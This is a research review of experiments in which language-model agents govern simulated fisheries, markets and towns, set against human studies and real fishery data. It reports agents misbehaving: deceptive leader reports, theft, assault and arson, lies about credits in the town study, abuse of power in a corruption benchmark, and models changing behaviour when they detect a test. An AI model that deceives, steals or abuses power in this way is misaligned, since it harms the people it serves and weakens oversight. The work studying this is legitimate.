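A single agent with the power to legislate doesn't need to win a vote, and unlike the kings in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, it can also limit everyone else's catch. But only six runs succeeded, four with Qwen 3.5 122B and two with Sonnet 4.5. The lawmaker still has to think of the right law, and lawmakers running on Haiku and the two GPT models never wrote a removal law. Lone lawmakers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than voters did. Rehm suggests letting the lawmaker reason for longer,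 which would show how much of the weak result comes from passing too few laws.

How a ballot describes a law also changes the vote. Rehm took one removal law from a run and put versions of it to all eight models outside the game. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent for immediate removal, and 55% when removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the deferred version, so most had understood it. But once the stock is down to 10 tons, the sustainable catch is 5 tons, which is not enough for even one agent. In the games, only 24 of the 66 deferred laws that came into force were followed by a removal, compared with 28 of the 31 that named an agent.

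### Elected leaders without power over the catch

A group may not need binding laws when the lake can support everyone. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested a fishery where agents elect a leader who can only persuade. Groups of 8 or 20 agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish for up to six months. Each month, the remaining fish multiply by a random number between 1 and 3, so on average they double, as in GovSim.

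Four agents are candidates, and the rest vote. The prompts give each candidate one of four attitudes: altruistic, prosocial (wanting everyone to do well, itself included), individualistic or competitive. Every month, the candidates publish agendas, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. All agents see the winning agenda before they fish, but each chooses its catch privately. Only the leader sees the true catches, and it writes a report on them that may be false. Many candidates promised quotas and penalties in their agendas, though the leader had no means of imposing either.

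Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with three models and report that elected leadership increased the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%, compared with groups that had no leader. Pooling their published averages for the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty prompt gives smaller gains, about 43% in catch and 58% in survival time. The next table shows the average number of months survived, out of six. A fixed leader is one the researchers appointed for the whole run.

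| Model, agents, prompt | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader | Fixed competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, 8, may deceive | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, may deceive | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, may deceive | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
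| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, may deceive | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The largest gain came in the honest groups of 20, which always collapsed in the first month without a leader and lasted 5.6 months with an elected one. Gemini's honest groups hardly needed help to survive, but an elected leader raised their total catch from 114 tons to 213. Without one, they fished too little, and the leader's agenda seems to have given them a better target. With GPT-4.1 in groups of eight, the gain in survival disappeared when the agents were allowed to deceive.

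Groups with a fixed prosocial leader outlasted groups with elected leaders in all eight combinations, while groups with a fixed competitive leader usually did worse than groups with no leader. Elections beat fixed leaders on average because the average for fixed leaders includes the bad ones. Elections are valuable because they protect a group that doesn't know which candidate to trust. Voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

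Part of the improvement may come from the makeup of the groups rather than from elections. Groups without a leader consisted entirely of neutral agents, while groups with elections also contained the four candidates. These included altruists who sometimes caught almost nothing, which left more fish in the lake whoever won. A fairer comparison would put the same candidates in a group that never votes.

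Agents in this fishery don't need to eat, so they can skip a month's fishing without harm and can always comply when a leader asks for restraint. In the worst of Rehm's lakes, an agenda that kept the catch sustainable would leave at least one agent without enough food.

### Punishment, imitation and voted norms

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishery in which agents do have to eat. Ten villagers each consume a fixed amount of fish a round. The run ends when the lake collapses or the first villager starves, and after 50 rounds at the latest. A stock of $S$ fish left after the harvest grows by

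$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{300}\right),$$

where $r$ is 0.2 in a harsh lake and 0.6 in a rich one. Growth peaks when 150 fish are left, at 15 a round in the harsh lake and 45 in the rich one.

Nobody tells the villagers this formula or how their effort turns into a catch, so they have to work both out from their own results and what they see of others. Each round they choose how hard to fish and may punish another villager by reducing its wealth. They also propose norms for the whole village in plain language and vote on them. The program shows everyone the winning norm but does not enforce it, so a breach has consequences only if another villager punishes it. The study describes punishment as costly, but its parameter list sets the punisher's cost at zero. If the language models played with that setting, they had little reason to do as SanctSim's members did and leave enforcement to others.

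Gupta and colleagues first tested the fishery with simple programmed agents. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation faded and the fish stock declined faster. Heavier penalties generally lengthened survival when $r$ was between 0.25 and 0.75, though not steadily. The harsh lake's $r$ is just below this range.

The researchers tested voting and imitation separately in the runs with language models. Under imitation, villagers see how well others are doing and may follow their example. The averages cover three models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B), both lakes, and groups whose prompts made them altruistic, selfish or mixed.

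| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither voting nor imitation | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Voting and imitation | about 23 |

The last figure is not in the study but follows from the overall average of 21.0. Voting on a norm added about 11 rounds, and imitation added almost nothing. Adding imitation to voting seems to have produced worse results than voting alone, perhaps because the villager with the most fish is often overfishing. Selfish groups did especially well with voting alone, lasting 38 rounds on average. The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models' groups lasted 32.3.

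The researchers did not run the language models without punishment, so the vote may have worked because villagers could punish those who ignored it, or because it gave the villagers a common target, as an elected leader's agenda does. The averages also combine the two lakes, so they don't show whether voted norms become less effective under scarcity, as Rehm's laws did.

In a wider comparison of seven models, with both voting and imitation available, the right amount of restraint depended on the lake. In the harsh lake, larger models lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting attitude. In the rich lake, altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes fished so little that a villager starved.

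## Changing the rules compared with changing the model

Voted laws rescued the fishers run by Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rehm's plentiful lake, but not those run by Mistral Large 3. How much contracts helped also varied widely between models. The effect of a rule therefore depends on which model has to follow it. One 2026 experiment changes the trading rules in a market while keeping the traders the same, and another changes the language model behind the residents of five simulated towns while keeping the laws the same.

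### One small market, five ways to trade

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, set up a market with four buyers and four sellers, who can each trade one unit per period. The buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines how the two split it. The largest possible surplus per period is

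$$(100-30)+(90-45)+(70-65)=120.$$

A fourth trade would lose 35, so three trades are best. Any price from 65 to 70 would attract exactly the right three buyers and three sellers.

Agents know their own value or cost and the public history of the market, but not what the others' units are worth to them. Chupilkin kept all of this fixed and changed only how they trade:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or ask. The program matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next pair, and continues while the bid is at least as high as the ask.
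- With posted offers, each seller names a price. The buyers then choose at the same time, each picking one seller or passing.
- With posted bids, the buyers name prices and the sellers choose.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive once per period in random order. Each can accept the best standing offer, post its own or pass.
- In bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Both sides name one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

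GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played ten markets of five periods under every rule.

| Trading rule | Surplus realised | Trades per period | Buyers' share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | Less than half |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | Less than half |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
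| Bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

### How each rule loses surplus

Agents have the least to do in the call market, because the program matches buyers with sellers. A buyer who values a unit at 100 can bid 75 and will probably still trade. Cautious bids and offers are most likely to block the third trade, where the buyer and seller have only 5 to share, and losing that trade reduces the total gains from trade by just 4%. The call market's results might be less impressive if the values and costs made the third trade worth more.

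Markets with posted prices lose surplus mainly because too few trades happen. Crowding is a likely cause. Each seller has one unit, so if all four buyers choose the cheapest offer, three of them buy nothing. The side that posted prices also got less of the surplus. Sellers set their offers low enough to attract buyers, who then got most of the surplus, and sellers got most of it when buyers posted bids.

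The continuous auction had almost as many trades as the call market but realised much less surplus. If those trades had always gone to the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs, with no more than three in a period, the market would have realised at least 80% of the surplus, so some trades must have gone to other agents. For example, a buyer who values a unit at 50 might arrive early and buy from the lowest-cost seller before the buyer who values it at 100 appears. Chupilkin also found that buyers bid further below their values, and sellers asked further above their costs, than in the call market. Because agents arrive only once per period, they cannot revise an offer that was too cautious.

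Random pairing limits the surplus that bargaining can achieve. If every pair traded whenever both agents could gain, the average surplus over all possible pairings would be 101.25, or about 84% of the maximum. Random pairing therefore accounts for about 16 of the 44 percentage points lost, and pairs that failed to agree account for the other 28. Agents who always traded when they could gain would lose nothing in a call market, so about half of the gap between the two rules would exist whatever model the agents ran on.

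Bargaining also produced the average price closest to the competitive range of 65 to 70. That average covers only completed trades, so a researcher who looked only at prices might have chosen bargaining, even though it wasted the most surplus.

### Model rankings that reverse

The next table gives the percentage of the possible surplus that each model realised.

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
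|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 |

Gemini scored 100% in the call market but only 35.2% in the continuous auction, while Claude did better in the continuous auction than in the call market. The models' ranking therefore depends on which market a study uses. Gemini ranked first and Claude last in the call market, but Claude ranked second and Gemini last in the continuous auction. Gemini's 81.0% in bargaining is close to the maximum of about 84% that random pairing allows.

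A rule's effect depends on the model, so we can't reliably predict a score by adding the model's usual advantage or disadvantage to the rule's average. For Gemini, this method predicts 70.5% in the continuous auction and 55.4% in bargaining, which is wrong by 35 and 26 points respectively. Across all 20 scores, differences between the rules' averages account for about 32% of the variation and differences between the models' averages for about 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular combinations of rule and model, though some of this is chance because each score averages only ten markets. These figures support Chupilkin's argument that researchers should attribute a result to the pair of model and institution.

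The program treated any reply it could not read as a pass. Some of Gemini's trouble in the continuous auction could therefore come from badly formatted replies, although nothing published suggests this happened often. The prompts also had to describe each rule, so their wording changed along with it. Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs, and he presents the percentages as evidence that rules matter in this market, not as stable measurements of how LLMs trade.

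### Five towns and their unenforced laws

Emergence AI, a company in New York, kept the rules the same and changed the models. Its *Emergence World* study placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each controlled the agents in one town, and a mixture of the four controlled those in the fifth. Every town had the same ten roles, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools (actions an agent can ask the program to carry out).

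Agents constantly lose energy and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn by presenting their achievements and winning each other's votes for a grant. Agents can also propose laws at the town hall. A proposal needs support from 70% of all agents, so in a town of ten, the proposer needs six others to agree. If it passes, the system carries it out, which can change the constitution or remove an agent from the town.

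Violence, theft and arson were illegal, but the published design describes no automatic penalty for them. The program enforced some rules by blocking actions, such as voting outside the town hall, but it let any agent punch another standing nearby. The only warning in the punching tool's description was that assault "may result in consequences". Victims could file a complaint at the police station, which created a record, but punishing anyone required a 70% vote. Unless the residents organised enforcement themselves, the bans were only written rules, like the one that failed in the Cournot market.

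The design also rewarded crime. Each agent started with three credits, and a thief took all of the victim's credits, up to ten. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "Influence", one of an agent's four needs, but also described physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations". The crime figures therefore partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

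### Crime, survival and votes

The company published survival and crime figures in the web version of *Emergence World*, and the number of new constitutional articles in the full paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 55% | 15 |
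| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 55–85% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes | 0 |

The crime totals depend heavily on how long each town lasted. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's lasted longer and had a much higher total. Crime also doesn't explain which towns survived. All ten of Gemini's residents survived constant fighting and arson, while GPT-5-mini's residents died because they neglected the actions they needed to survive, so automatic fines for violence would not have helped them.

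Claude's residents adopted twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents. The company describes their later voting as a rubber stamp. Of the votes cast in the town, 98% were in favour, a figure Gizmodo misreported as the share of proposals that passed. The voting system may have inflated this figure. A proposal passed as soon as six agents had joined its proposer, and the town's 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each. As many as three residents could have opposed a typical law without voting on it.

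Claude's town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed lies about money. In 18 messages, agents asked for help and claimed to have no credits when records showed they had some. The mixed town had seven such messages, Grok's had four and Gemini's had three. Claude's 18 messages came from only a few episodes, since the same lie sent to five neighbours counts as five messages. Still, the count suggests that these agents took more care to avoid theft than lying. When choosing an action, agents saw tool descriptions that labelled theft, assault and arson as criminal, but they saw no such warning about lying because it required only ordinary speech.

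### The same models in mixed company

Offences made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Claude's two agents in the mixed town committed three offences in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude town. One agent committed all three on the tenth day, after a neighbour had twice burned down its home. It threatened the neighbour and then stole from it twice.

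*Emergence World* attributes these changes to the norms of the surrounding population, which is plausible but hard to establish from this town. Each role was filled by only one model, so the effects of role and model are hard to separate. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the offences, while the third committed only three offences, so agents with the same model and neighbours could behave very differently. Crime levelled off late in the run, but by then seven of the ten residents had died, leaving fewer agents to commit it. The dead included Mira, one of the two main offenders, which had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

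The counts are uncertain. The company's web report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also gives two figures, 28 and 56, for how many fires the worst arsonist set. These discrepancies are too small to change the contrast with Claude's town, but they make finer comparisons unreliable.

### One published run per town

The company ran each town "several times", without saying how many, and published figures from one representative run. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but the overall character of each town stayed the same. If so, chance probably doesn't explain the largest differences, such as Claude's town surviving while Grok's died out. But figures from one run can't confirm this or show how much survival and crime varied.

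Recording many actions does not solve the problem, because the residents of a town react to one another. A town is therefore closer to one observation than to ten. In Grok's town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back, and the retaliation soon spread to theft. Without the first punch, much of what followed might have been different.

A single run of Rehm's fishery can be misleading. In the plentiful lake without laws, groups of GPT-5.4 Nano agents lasted all twelve rounds in four of five runs. The published average implies that the fifth group lasted only two rounds. Someone who saw only that run could conclude that the model destroys a shared resource almost immediately.

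More runs would show how these models behave under Emergence AI's laws, but not under other laws. An automatic fine might deter Gemini's thieves but make no difference to Claude's residents, who never stole in their own town. A second season began on 29 June 2026 with the same roles, more models and unexpected shocks, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). Because it added new models and shocks together, comparing it with the first season would not isolate the effect of either.

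### Testing every model under every rule

A full crossing, such as Chupilkin's market, tests every model under every set of rules, with repeated runs of each combination. Comparing rules with only one model would not show whether another model responds differently, and comparing models under only one set of rules can give a ranking that reverses under another set.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) tested each model under three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. The communist system concentrates executive power, while the other two have more independent oversight. The agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. Another language model checked the transcripts for abuses of power. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it judged at least one passage serious enough to count as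 a failure.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost every time. Their conclusion depends heavily on that exception. For Claude and GPT-5 mini alone, average failure rates differ by 58 percentage points between the best and worst systems but by only 21 between the two models. When all six models are included, the gap between systems falls to 21 points and the gap between models rises to 57.

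Claude had fewer failures than GPT-5 mini under the communist and socialist systems but slightly more under the federal one. That reversal is much less convincing than Gemini's in the trading experiment, because the federal difference is only between eight failures in ten runs and nine in twelve.

Besides oversight, the three systems differ in their number of agents (21, 23 and 28), offices and economic policies, and their transcripts vary in length. One bad passage fails a run, so a run with a longer transcript has more chances to fail. A cleaner test would keep the same agents and offices and change only one power, such as whether an auditor can block a payment.

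*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) reports a larger experiment that combined seven forms of government with three models and two sets of tasks. For a single model, the gap in scores between the best and worst forms exceeded 57 percentage points, and the best form changed with the model and the task. The scores measure how well a team completes its work, so they don't show which form would keep a society alive or prevent crime.

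The towns would suit a crossed experiment of this kind. Theft could carry only a warning in some towns and an automatic fine in others, and the program could block it in the rest. With the same five populations and ten runs of each combination, this would take 150 towns. The runs might not need the full 15 days, since the company says its towns diverged within the first week.

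## What carries over to economies with legal systems

Sandbox experiments may suggest two inferences about real economies, and an experiment can support one without supporting the other because they rest on different assumptions. The first is that real economies will collapse once AI agents act in them, because a sandbox without institutions collapsed. The second is that a law would rescue a real economy, because a similar rule rescued the sandbox.

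A collapse in the sandbox implies a collapse in a real setting only if the real setting lacks the missing rules or has them only on paper, the agents would behave the same way under real instructions, and nobody would change the rules in time. A rule that rescued the simulation can be expected to help in a real setting only if a real authority could enforce it and would pay to do so, the agents would respond to real penalties as they did to simulated ones, and the simulation measured success by something people care about. For example, the detector in the Cournot market made firms specialise less, but the published scores do not show that customers paid less.

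Experiments with people and records from real fisheries can test some of these assumptions.

### People without an outside enforcer

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether people could manage a common-pool resource with agreements, fines, or both. Eight people at a time divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on how much everyone put in. At the Nash equilibrium, each person would put 8 tokens into the shared resource, for a total of 64. The group would earn considerably more if the total were 36.

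People who could not talk put in more than 64 tokens, so they did worse than selfish players who calculated correctly. When people could meet face to face between rounds, they agreed on lower amounts and mostly kept their promises, though nothing forced them to and they saw only the group's total. When they could not talk but could pay to fine each other, they overused the resource less, but they spent so much on fines that their net earnings fell substantially. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after subtracting the fines.

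These results support inferring human behavior from a simulated collapse only for groups of strangers who cannot talk. GovSim's agents could talk every month, and most of the 2024 models still emptied the lake, so their failures are poor evidence of what people would do. Overuse was also less damaging in the laboratory game than in a lake, because it did not shrink the resource in the next round.

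People often make rules where the state has made none. The political scientist Edella Schlager compared case studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers, none of them managed by a government. She found that 33 groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, and 11 had no organisation at all. Researchers may prefer to write about groups with interesting rules, so the true share of groups with rules could be lower. Still, a real fishery without government management is not necessarily like a simulated society without institutions.

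A weakly enforced law can also do worse than conversation. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis had villagers in Colombia play a similar game about time spent in a forest. Players could talk in five villages, while in five others a rule limited each player to the amount that was best for the group. The rule carried a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round and a fine for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk.

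### The same punishment in sixteen places

The same rule with the same payoffs can produce very different results in different places. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game that Teo and Bin Tareaf later gave to small language models. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for eight of the cities.

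| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished free riders, but much more in how often people punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and the cities with more of it had much lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment, since people who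 had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round.

Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where more people thought it acceptable to evade taxes or dodge fares. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that good courts and informal sanctions work better together than apart. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot show that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment, because the countries differ in many other ways. But if Herrmann and colleagues are right, results from a sandbox without courts may underestimate how well peer punishment would work in a country that has them.

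Teo's models looked unusually bad at using sanctions because he compared them with people who contributed far more once they could punish each other. Had he compared them with players in Athens or Riyadh, their failure to benefit from punishment would have looked fairly ordinary.

People's earlier experience with enforcement can also affect how they use it. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues had 288 students manage a simulated resource for real money. Some groups began with neither conversation nor fines, some with both, and some with fines alone, which invited abuse. Half the groups then received guidance on discussing whether and why to use sanctions. After an abusive start, groups without guidance tended to abandon enforcement or build cruder systems. Groups with guidance learned to coordinate their fines and cooperated better. Most simulated societies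 start with no such history, so they cannot show how a population that distrusts its enforcers would respond to a new law.

### Catch shares in real fisheries

Catch shares are the closest real-world counterpart to giving each GovSim agent its own quota. Scientists set a limit on the total catch, and each fisher, community or cooperative holds a guaranteed share of it. A share becomes more valuable as the fishery improves, so its holder has a reason to support conservation. Without a guaranteed share, fishers race to catch fish before others do and lobby for a higher limit.

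Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compiled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries met this definition in 2003, and the rate among fisheries with catch shares was about half that of the others.

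The fisheries with catch shares were not a random sample. Many were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and might have done well under any rules. But before they adopted catch shares, they had been heading towards collapse much like the rest. The researchers also matched them with similar fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species. In these comparisons, catch shares lowered the rate of collapse by about 7 percentage points, plus about half a point for each year in place. The rate among other fisheries was rising by 0.54 points a year, so catch shares roughly cancelled the trend.

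Costello, Gaines and Lynham also estimated that only 9% of fisheries would have been collapsed in 2003 if all of them had switched to catch shares in 1970. The estimate assumes that the other 99% of fisheries would have responded like the 1% that adopted catch shares. Predicting the effects of a law from a simulated rule requires the same kind of extrapolation. They caution against treating their results as a blanket endorsement, since they studied only one type of catch share and its success depends on local conditions.

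Another weakness is that the study measures collapse by fish caught rather than fish in the sea. A strict new quota could make a recovering fishery look collapsed, which would understate the benefit of catch shares. A more serious weakness is that the study cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effect of a catch limit, because a catch-share system combines a limit on the total catch with individual rights to parts of it, and some of the fisheries in the comparison may have had neither. In GovSim, an enforced limit alone would keep the lake full.

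Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, expanded the analysis and again found that catch shares prevented collapse, and in some versions reversed it. They acknowledged that later studies had both reinforced and challenged the finding. Even if the finding holds, the evidence comes mostly from waters within 200 miles of a coast, where a national government can enforce the shares. International waters are closer to a simulated society, because agreements there have to work without a national government to enforce them.

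### What simulated enforcement leaves out

In most of the simulations with enforced rules, the program detects every breach and acts on it immediately, at no cost. *Sketching a Model on Fisheries Enforcement and Compliance* (Coelho, Filipe and Ferreira, 2023) considers imperfect enforcement. The deterrence condition from the Cournot market still applies, but a fishing firm can also choose how far to exceed its quota. A firm that maximizes its expected profit keeps fishing until the extra profit from another ton equals the expected extra fine. As an invented example, suppose the profit from catching $q$ tons is $20q-q^2$ thousand dollars, the quota is 5 tons and the fine is $20,000 for each ton above it.

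| Chance of detection and conviction | Expected fine per extra ton | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | 5 tons |
| 50% | $10,000 | 5 tons |
| 25% | $5,000 | 7.5 tons |
| 1 in 16 | $1,250 | 9.4 tons |
| 0% | $0 | 10 tons |

The fine would produce perfect compliance in a simulation where every violation is detected, but it would hardly change the firm's catch at the inspection rate in the Colombian villages.

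Detection also costs money for aircraft, patrol vessels, police and court staff. Coelho and colleagues find that the best affordable policy therefore leaves fewer fish in the sea than the best policy would if enforcement were free. A rule that fully protects a resource in a simulation may cost more to enforce than the resource is worth.

In real legal systems, punishment often comes late. In Portugal, European funding improved surveillance at sea, but people in the industry still complain about slow courts and duties split among several agencies. Delay can weaken deterrence, and in *Restitution Over Deterrence* it also made returning catches less effective.

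A few of the earlier experiments include one complication of this kind, such as false reports, prices set just under a regulator's limit, or contracts that need interpreting.

Unclear identity has received less attention. In a simulation, each agent has a fixed identity, so an expelled agent cannot return under another name. Suppose a law limits each agent fishing the GovSim lake to 10 tons a month, and one operator registers five agents in addition to the original five. All ten can obey the law and still empty a full lake in a month. The operator would also hold half the votes on any new law. Real authorities have to identify the person or company behind an agent before they can collect a fine or count a vote.

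### Simulated workers with biased courts

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest attempt to include such problems. The researchers simulated a company and three workers in an isolated town for four months. The company tried to maximise profit by cutting wages, demanding overtime or spending less on safety. The workers could negotiate, sue, protest or strike. The researchers measured the workers' welfare with a score that combined their cash, hours, hourly wage and the company's spending on safety.

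DeepSeek-Chat controlled both sides and ran the legal system. A legislature reviewed lawsuits and could add, change or remove laws. Courts decided whether someone had broken a law, and an enforcement module chose the penalty. A court could not punish anyone for something that no law forbade. Each legal setting had six runs.

| Legal setting | Workers' average welfare | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
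| No laws | 58.75 | 11.80 |
| Laws that develop from nothing | 67.52 | 7.21 |
| Basic labour laws from the start | 74.72 | 7.35 |
| Basic labour laws, with costly lawsuits | 69.63 | 9.46 |

Without laws, the workers did slightly better at first, because strikes and sabotage forced the company to make concessions. The company then tried to divide the workers by offering bonuses to individuals. In seven of its eight attempts over the six runs, fewer than two workers kept protesting. Where laws could develop, the company ignored the first lawsuits because it had not broken any law. The legislature began to close loopholes in the second month, and the company moved to other ways of exploiting workers until the most common ones were closed.

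In another setting, every ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The workers then filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. A legal system that usually favours one side may therefore do more damage than its biased rulings alone, because the favoured side also sues more often.

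The rise in the company's lawsuits is probably too large to be due to chance. The welfare differences are less certain. If the standard deviations describe variation between runs, six runs are too few to establish either that developing laws raised welfare or that costly lawsuits lowered it.

*Law in Silico* includes delayed legislation, evasion, costly lawsuits and biased rulings, more than most simulations do. But the bias is built into the program, so no agent has to offer or accept a bribe. The bias also affects the courts and the legislature at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which of the two does more harm. And because one model plays the company, the workers and the judges, they may agree on what a law means more readily than real opponents would.

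### A warning that eliminated crime

The same study asked 10,000 simulated people from four unnamed countries whether they would steal from a luxury shop, attack someone with a bottle in a bar, or take part in the sex trade. It then compared the share who chose each crime with official figures where these existed. The next table shows the percentages for theft and assault.

| Crime and country | Official rate | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
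|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, A | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Theft, B | 1.57 | 1.79 | 1.59 |
| Theft, C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Theft, D | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.41 |
| Assault, A | 0.26 | 0.25 | 11.99 |
| Assault, B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 7.13 |
| Assault, C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 36.24 |
| Assault, D | 0.03 | 2.17 | 41.00 |

Qwen's figures for the first three countries are close to the official crime rates, but the two measure different things. The official rates cover crimes recorded across a whole population, while the simulated rates show how many people would commit a crime when placed in one tempting situation. The close match could therefore be a coincidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated rates for poorer countries are high because they reflect unrecorded crimes. Underreporting is a real problem, but using it to explain the excess makes it hard to tell when the simulation's rates are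 too high.

The researchers also varied what the simulated people believed about punishment. In country A, crime rose sharply when the prompt said that people rarely got into trouble, and all three crimes fell to zero when it said serious consequences were likely. Real penalties don't eliminate theft, so the agents responded in the right direction but far too strongly. A simulation like this could therefore make a modest law look like a complete solution.

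### How far simulated societies resemble real ones

*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar mismatches across social, economic, policy and psychological simulations. In the studies it covers, language models gave less weight to losses and more to immediate rewards than people do. Both differences matter for the design of rules, because a fine is a loss and conservation requires patience. Models may also detect that they are in an experiment and change their behaviour. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gaps may have changed. Even with newer models, checking a simulated policy still requires a costly real-world trial.

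A more recent simulation found that agents handle money very differently from people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) placed 100 agents in a town modelled on part of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and no government. A 12-fold increase in tourist arrivals raised business revenue 4.6-fold, but wages hardly moved and the agents almost never changed a price. Twenty randomly chosen agents also received 5,000 rupees each. After about two weeks, they had spent 3% to 4% of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

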